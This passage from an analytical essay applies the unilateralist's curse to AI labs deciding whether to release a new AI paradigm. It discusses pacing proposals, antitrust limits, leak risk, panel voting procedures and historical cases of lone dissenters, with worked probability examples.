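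Amodei still rejects a full pause. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes their bill, which would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. All these measures limit how fast or how far AI advances. They would treat two paradigms alike if their systems were equally capable and equally well guarded.

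OpenAI's proposal of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, has more bearing on the choice of paradigm. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). A lab whose paradigm was easier to monitor could then go further than its rivals, which would give them a commercial reason to adopt a safer paradigm. This would raise the chance of adoption, which the fifth lab had to guess.

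The details could also favour the current paradigm. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This suits language models but would be hard to apply to a system like LeCun's, which predicts how the world will change. The developer of such a system might struggle to show that it met the standard, or might escape a limit written for language models.

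All of this is still voluntary. An Axios article reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The proposals also deal mostly with training and releasing models. Even if every company followed them, the fifth lab could probably publish a written recipe without asking the other four.

### Outsiders, secrets, competition law and delay

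An agreement cannot directly restrain actors that have not joined it, but those actors often depend on its members. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. If American labs held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

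These are one analyst's estimates and they concern speed, but the distinction they rest on also matters for a new method. If everyone inside the agreement keeps the method secret, an outsider that would have learned it from a published paper cannot use it, but one that discovers it independently can publish it at any time. Before giving up on an agreement because some labs refuse to sign, the others should find out whether those labs would discover the method independently or only learn it from a paper.

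Consultation may also spread the information the actors want to protect. Suppose only one lab knows of a harmful method with a true value of −1. If it decides alone, it has a 16 per cent chance of releasing the method. If it consults four other labs and accepts a majority vote, the chance of a mistaken decision falls to 3 per cent, but each of the four might leak the method. With a 2 per cent chance of a leak from each, the total chance that the method gets out is about 11 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance from each, it is about 21 per cent, which is higher than if the lab had decided alone.

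A lab can reduce this risk by revealing as little as possible. It could first ask what others would think of a method with certain general properties, such as making a system much cheaper to train. A trusted go-between could then tell it whether any other lab had found something similar, without revealing the details to either side. Evaluators with access to several labs might serve as go-betweens, although Amodei proposed them for a different purpose and labs would have to trust them with their most valuable secrets.

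Competition law makes it harder for rival companies to decide together. US officials have generally been sceptical of requests for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", while the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that labs with concerns would get a meeting. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a 2014 policy statement gives companies some comfort when they share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not necessarily settle whether they may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

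AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

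Critics also suspect the labs' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they support structured talks on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. These objections have some force even if the labs mean well, because an agreement meant to protect the public could contain many of the same rules as one meant to keep out competitors.

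The legal advice in Mondaq is to define any collaboration narrowly and let each company keep making its own decisions. This rules out much of what a binding vote is supposed to do. Labs could still share evidence about the risks of a method and then decide separately. If the evidence brought their estimates close together, a vote would have little of the curse left to correct. A funder with no competitors might be freer to ask for opinions and promise to follow them.

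Delay also has drawbacks. According to Anews, OpenAI argued for common standards partly from its own experience, because it had fallen behind competitors when it stopped developing its strongest models for a time in September to work on safety. The people who would have benefited from a good method also have to wait, and they cannot know what they are missing.

The delay would have to be quite harmful to outweigh the benefit of pooling. Suppose half of all methods are worth −1 and half are worth +0.5. Five labs that have independent errors and average their estimates do better than one lab that decides at once, unless the delay destroys more than half the value of the good methods. If the five labs share half the variance of their errors, the single lab does better once the delay destroys more than about a quarter of that value. A consultation of a few weeks would seldom destroy that much,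 but one that lasted years easily could.

Waiting is also more useful if people learn something in the meantime. Amodei thinks slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He thinks current models are an excellent source of evidence about those dangers. For a new paradigm, a delay would be easier to justify if the lab could name the experiments it would run and the results that would change its mind.

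### A procedure for a funder or lab

A funder or lab could take these problems into account by following a fixed procedure before it advances a paradigm.

1. It writes down the exact step it is considering, who else could take it, and whether anyone could undo it.
2. It chooses a panel, perhaps of five people, and includes at least one who examined the paradigm and decided against pursuing it. It records any personal or financial ties between the members.
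3. It fixes the decision rule before anyone gives an estimate. It might, for example, go ahead only if the average estimate is positive, or only if three of the five members agree.
4. Each member works alone and writes down separate estimates of the safety gained, the chance of adoption, the capability spillover and the effect on the speed of AI development, with reasons for each.
5. The members read one another's estimates, share what evidence they safely can, and discuss their disagreements. They may then revise their estimates, but the organisation keeps the originals.
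6. It applies the rule and records the result, including how many members were opposed. It does not reopen the question without new evidence.

The members write down their estimates first so that their errors stay independent. If the head of the lab begins by explaining why the paradigm is promising, the members may all lean the same way. A later discussion can still introduce shared errors, but the original estimates would show how much the members changed their minds and in which direction.

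The organisation has to fix the rule in advance because a vote and an average can give different answers from the same estimates. Otherwise, someone who had seen the estimates and wanted to proceed would be tempted to argue for whichever rule allowed it. An average is better if the organisation trusts its members to report honestly, while a vote is safer if some of them stand to gain from the decision.

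The best rule also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An organisation deciding on a small pilot that it can stop might require only a simple majority. Before publishing a working recipe, it might require four votes out of five, even though it would then sometimes withhold a good method.

Experience supports some parts of this procedure more than others. The recombinant-DNA moratorium showed that scientists can wait for a joint decision, though only for a few months. The horsepox case suggests that outside advice may make little difference when the organisation has not promised to give it any particular weight. Researchers have tested voting with and without discussion in jury experiments, but the jurors chose between two simple options and had no careers at stake.

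The case for averaging is mathematical and depends on the members' errors being fairly independent. No published study seems to have tested the full procedure (private estimates, then discussion, then a fixed rule) on decisions about advancing AI. It is also unclear whether estimating a paradigm's effects separately helps people judge it better, since they might adjust the figures to support the conclusion they already favour.

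A funder could start by testing the procedure on small grants. It could ask the panel to predict how well each project would work and which other groups would take up the results, then compare the estimates from before and after the discussion with what happened a year or two later. This would show whether discussion had made the estimates more accurate or only more alike. It would reveal much less about the chance of a catastrophe, but the funder would know how far to trust the panel's predictions about adoption before relying on it for an irreversible decision.

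## When acting alone is the better choice

Any procedure that restrains mistaken actors will sometimes stop one who is right. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own principle of conformity. They "backtest" the principle by asking how history would have gone if everyone had followed it, and find it "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks and dissidents who faced hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to stop them.

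### Ellsberg and his silent colleagues

The main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with clearance to read them presumably thought that a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept the documents secret, which seems wrong.

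Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may make acting alone look better than it was, because people may remember spectacular successes even if failures were more common. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote, since many outsiders might have favoured the leak. This second reply is rather too permissive, because someone who chooses the electorate after forming an opinion can usually find one that agrees.

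The more important reply in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm overall. The curse makes a group more likely to act, while fear and obedience make it less likely to. If past scholars were far too deferential to authority, the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of independence.

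Suppose law and custom already make each of the five labs demand an estimate of +2, which is above their best shared threshold of 1.13. They then withhold a method with a true value of +1 about 42 per cent of the time. If every lab added another 1.13 to allow for the curse, they would withhold it 92 per cent of the time. An actor therefore has to know whether its group is already biased for or against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that science now has little or no bias against it, because scientists win prizes for being original and for being first.

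Fear also limited what Ellsberg could learn from his colleagues' silence. Leaking secrets is a crime, so an official who favoured a leak might still keep quiet. In the earlier publication game, each person's private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. If only one in twenty people with favourable evidence dared to act on it, someone with favourable evidence and thirty silent colleagues should still think a leak 58 per cent likely to do good. If nobody were afraid, just two silent colleagues would be enough to lower that probability to 25 per cent.

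### The claim that the curse is mostly good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, extends the historical objection by adding Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman to the list of people who did good by acting alone. It notes that the 2013 version of the original paper admitted that the principle of conformity might have required Galileo to obey the Church. The post argues that societies still punish dissenters, people still conform by instinct, and better ways of doing things are hard to find, so a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle. It accepts that weapons technology needs more caution, but holds that people already understand those dangers and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. It concludes that anyone who wants restraint should argue from specific harms rather than from a general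 principle.

That last demand is reasonable, but the examples are weak evidence about the curse, and none much resembles publishing a method that nobody can withdraw. Schindler and Tubman rescued people from persecutors and slaveholders who did not share their goals, so there was no disagreement about how best to serve a common good. A commenter makes much the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg, and adds that most of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Semmelweis, who had doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, could watch the death rate and stop if it rose. Petrov, a Soviet officer, helped prevent an irreversible step in 1983 by judging that a warning of American missiles was false.

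The same commenter thinks the curse is a greater danger within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, because many of its members came together around similar ideas of the common good. The same could be true of AI labs whose founders were worried about safety. The horsepox paper suggests that well-meaning people can pose a risk even where the dangers are well known.

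Other commenters disagreed about whether history is a useful guide. One thought acting alone might be "good until it suddenly isn't". If the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas a future invention might determine whether humanity survives. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same. Someone suggested the printing press as an older invention that gave one person such power, but a printed text achieves little unless many readers agree with it, while instructions for building a more powerful AI system might need only one reader capable of following them.

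One comment proposes a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own views of the world but combine many views before taking an important action. This resembles Bostrom and colleagues' "comply in action, defy in thought", but adds another reason to defy in thought, which is that agreement among people who think alike is poor evidence. In research, however, thought and action are hard to separate, because an idea for a new training method remains a guess until somebody spends time and money trying it.

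### Why research needs a stubborn minority

A scientific community can do badly if all its members sensibly pursue the most promising idea. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Even if it was unreasonable of them to continue, science was better off than if everyone had given up.

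Kitcher then imagines N chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. With n people working on it, method i succeeds with probability

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the highest chance the method could ever reach and k measures how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. The best number of people to put on the first, more promising method is

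n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

unless this exceeds N, in which case everyone should use it. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the two ceilings are 60 and 20 per cent. If everybody uses the better method, the chance of success is 60 per cent. The best division puts 61 people on it and 39 on the other, which raises the chance to 74 per cent. With only 20 chemists, they should all use the better method.

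Moving just ten of the hundred to the worse method raises the chance to 67 per cent, about half the possible gain. The first few people on a neglected method add the most, and losing them barely affects the crowded one. Kitcher warns that some methods achieve little until a critical mass of people works on them, so a whole laboratory may have to switch at once. This may be true of a new AI paradigm if small trials reveal little about large systems.

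Kitcher also shows that ambition can produce some of this diversity without anyone planning it. If the chemists care only about winning a prize, some will choose the less crowded method because they would share the chance of winning with fewer people. They would split 85 to 15, with a 70 per cent chance of success. A lab should check whether rivals are already exploring an unpopular paradigm before it concludes that nobody else will.

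The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a related conclusion with a model of doctors choosing between an established drug and a new one that works slightly better. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better and learns from the results of colleagues they are in contact with. When all the doctors share results with each other, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole group to drop the new drug. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer links between doctors were slower to agree but more often agreed on the better drug.

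Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of assumptions. Zollman had assumed that the old drug worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. In groups of six, the advantage of having fewer links fell to about two percentage points when the new drug's success rate was 51 per cent, and disappeared at 53 per cent. They conclude that restricting communication is bad advice in general, but that temporary disagreement helps a group across many models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways to improve a team's solutions work by preserving different ideas until the team reaches a consensus. A lab can therefore justify persisting with an unpopular idea for a while, but it should keep sharing what it safely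 can and considering others' results.

These arguments support exploring a paradigm at small scale much more than releasing it or scaling it up. In Kitcher's model, the only harm from trying a bad method is lost knowledge, whereas a powerful AI system could harm people who had no part in the research. Each additional researcher also adds to the risk, since any of them might leak a method that works. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 18 per cent with ten people and 55 per cent with 39. The ten-person team would get about half the scientific gain of the larger one, with a third of the risk.

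### Leaving the consequences to others

Researchers might go further and say that judging the consequences is somebody else's job. Armstrong gives this view some support. He notes that institutions often catch mistakes later, and that societies design some institutions to make good use of biased people. A lawyer, for example, is free to argue just one side because the other side has a lawyer too. Markets and academic debate work similarly, so individual errors often do limited damage.

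Such protections are often missing for new technologies with extreme risks, such as future AI. Even there, Armstrong concludes only that a company should not rely on its first judgement, not that it must always hold back.

Thomas Douglas, one of the three authors who named the curse, asks in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014) whether scientists may ignore how others will use their discoveries. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

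Douglas thinks the best defence of this attitude is a division of moral labour. Defence lawyers usually serve their clients and leave it to the courts to reach a just verdict. Similarly, scientists could pursue knowledge while expert bodies assessed how people might misuse it. This would avoid duplicated work and give the assessment to people trained for it.

But this arrangement works only if the expert bodies assess the risks. Douglas found that ethics committees mostly examined how researchers conducted their studies and seldom asked about later misuse of the results. Even good regulators would not remove every duty from scientists, because a brief check in the rare cases of clear and severe risk takes little effort and might prevent a disaster. He concludes that, at most, scientists may leave the assessment to others except where the risk is clear and severe. Testing a new training method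 on a small model would probably count as ordinary research, but publishing a working recipe for much more powerful systems probably would not.

Scientists also excuse themselves by saying that someone else would soon make the same discovery. Douglas doubts that this is always true. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days, and any of them could have broken the agreement, but the pause lasted a year. A year's delay might be enough to introduce new rules or defences.

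### Majorities with one source, and vetoes

Being outnumbered is a good reason for doubt only if the majority's members reached their views independently. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines that 90 per cent of people take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10 per cent follow many different teachers and all disagree with the guru. Suppose 27 people follow a guru who is right 80 per cent of the time, and three others, who are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently reach the opposite answer. If both answers were equally likely at the start, there is a 76 per cent chance that the three are right.

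The treatment of ulcers is a real example. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. From 1958 John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics, reportedly with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities fined him. Decades later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

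A lone dissenter can still be more likely wrong than right even if its peers all relied on the same source. If four labs independently reject a method and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a fifth lab that is just as reliable and disagrees has only a 7 per cent chance of being right. If all four instead copied one evaluator who is right 80 per cent of the time, the fifth lab's chance rises only to 37 per cent, because the four rejections count as one judgement but the evaluator is more reliable than the fifth lab.

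Going ahead despite an objection is easier to defend when every member of a group has a veto. Such a group blocks many good initiatives, as the earlier figures for spoiling showed. If four of the five labs support a common safety standard and the fifth refuses to sign, the four could adopt it among themselves and would still be following the majority's judgement. A researcher whose pilot needs the approval of every member of a funding panel could reasonably take it to another funder if only one member had objected. The researcher should first find out what the others really thought, because people who mildly disapprove may stay quiet once somebody else has objected.

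### When holding back is not neutral

A lab with a safer method might also argue that it has no neutral option, because a few firms chose the current AI paradigm without consulting anyone, and withholding the method would help keep that paradigm in place.

The premise is only partly right. A few firms decide how to train the leading systems, and the public has never voted on their methods. But the paradigm also grew out of published research and many separate decisions, some of which, such as the development of RLHF, were partly meant to improve safety. Customers then adopted the products, but they judged the products' usefulness, not how easy the technology would be to align.

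The danger of the current paradigm matters more. The value of releasing an alternative already depends on what would happen otherwise, so a more dangerous default raises s, the safety gained by adoption. A lab that includes this danger in s counts it twice if it also treats it as a separate reason to release. The gain also depends on developers switching. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they will, there is an 80 per cent chance that the old danger continues, along with any spillover from the release.

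The argument should change the fifth lab's mind only if its peers overlooked something. In the earlier example, the lab's estimate is +1 and four informed labs have declined under the naive rule, so the expected value is −0.54. If everyone knows that the default is dangerous, new methods might be worth +0.5 on average instead of zero. That raises the expected value only to −0.42, because the other four labs took the same danger into account and still declined.

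The result changes if the other four labs wrongly treated holding back as harmless. If they left out a harm of 1 that release would prevent, the expected value rises to about −0.09. If they left out a harm of 2, it rises to +0.24. The fifth lab would need some evidence of this mistake, such as written assessments in which its peers listed the dangers of release but none of the dangers of holding back.

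Without such evidence, any optimist could use the argument. Bengio could use it to support AI systems without goals, and LeCun could use it to support systems with explicit goals. The faults of the current paradigm do not show which alternative is better, or whether either is safe enough to release now. If a few optimistic firms did impose the current paradigm on everyone, they probably overrated it. A lone lab that imposed a replacement in the same way would probably overrate it too.

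### When a lone actor's case is strong

Acting alone is easiest to justify when the others' inaction reveals little and a mistake would do little damage. The table gives the expected value of going ahead for a lab with an estimate of +1, under the same assumptions as before. The last column also assumes that the lab can prevent nine-tenths of the harm from a bad step while keeping all the benefits of a good one.

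| Informed labs that declined | Irreversible step | Mostly reversible step |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | +0.59 |
| One | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Two | −0.21 | +0.10 |
| Four | −0.54 | −0.02 |

After two refusals, a lab should abandon an irreversible step but could still take a reversible one. These figures depend on the lab noticing the harm in time and being willing to stop, so the lab should decide in advance what would make it stop and let somebody outside the project check.

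A lone actor has more reason to trust its own estimate when few others could act. If only one funder can pay for a pilot, its refusal stops the pilot, because no other funder with a more optimistic estimate can go ahead instead. That funder should still allow for ordinary error, but it need not correct for the curse. It should also consider who could act later, because a method that only one lab can use today may be within reach of twenty in a few years.

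Peers who have never examined the initiative provide no evidence against it. Peers with a conflict of interest, such as Ellsberg's colleagues, provide less evidence than they seem to. An actor who discounts their views for this reason should examine its own interests just as closely, since a lab that expects to profit from a new paradigm also has a conflict of interest. The best people to ask are those who understand the method and have nothing to gain or lose.

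Private evidence can also justify disagreeing with informed peers. As an earlier example showed, a lab whose errors are half as large as its peers' could still expect a small benefit after four refusals. But if the lab can safely share its evidence, it should do so and see whether its peers change their minds. Acting alone on the evidence makes sense only when sharing it would break a confidence or reveal the dangerous method. Even then, a trusted outsider might be able to judge whether the evidence is as strong as the lab believes.

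Lykoudis had a fairly strong case by these standards. He had results from his own patients, most of his colleagues were relying on one flawed study, and he could stop the treatment if it failed. Many people could have leaked Ellsberg's documents, and the leak could not be undone, so his case depended mainly on his colleagues' conflicts of interest. The fifth lab's case for publishing its recipe is weak, since four informed peers have declined to publish it and publication is irreversible. The lab would have a much better case for a ten-person trial on small models, because it could stop the trial at any time and show the results to the other four.
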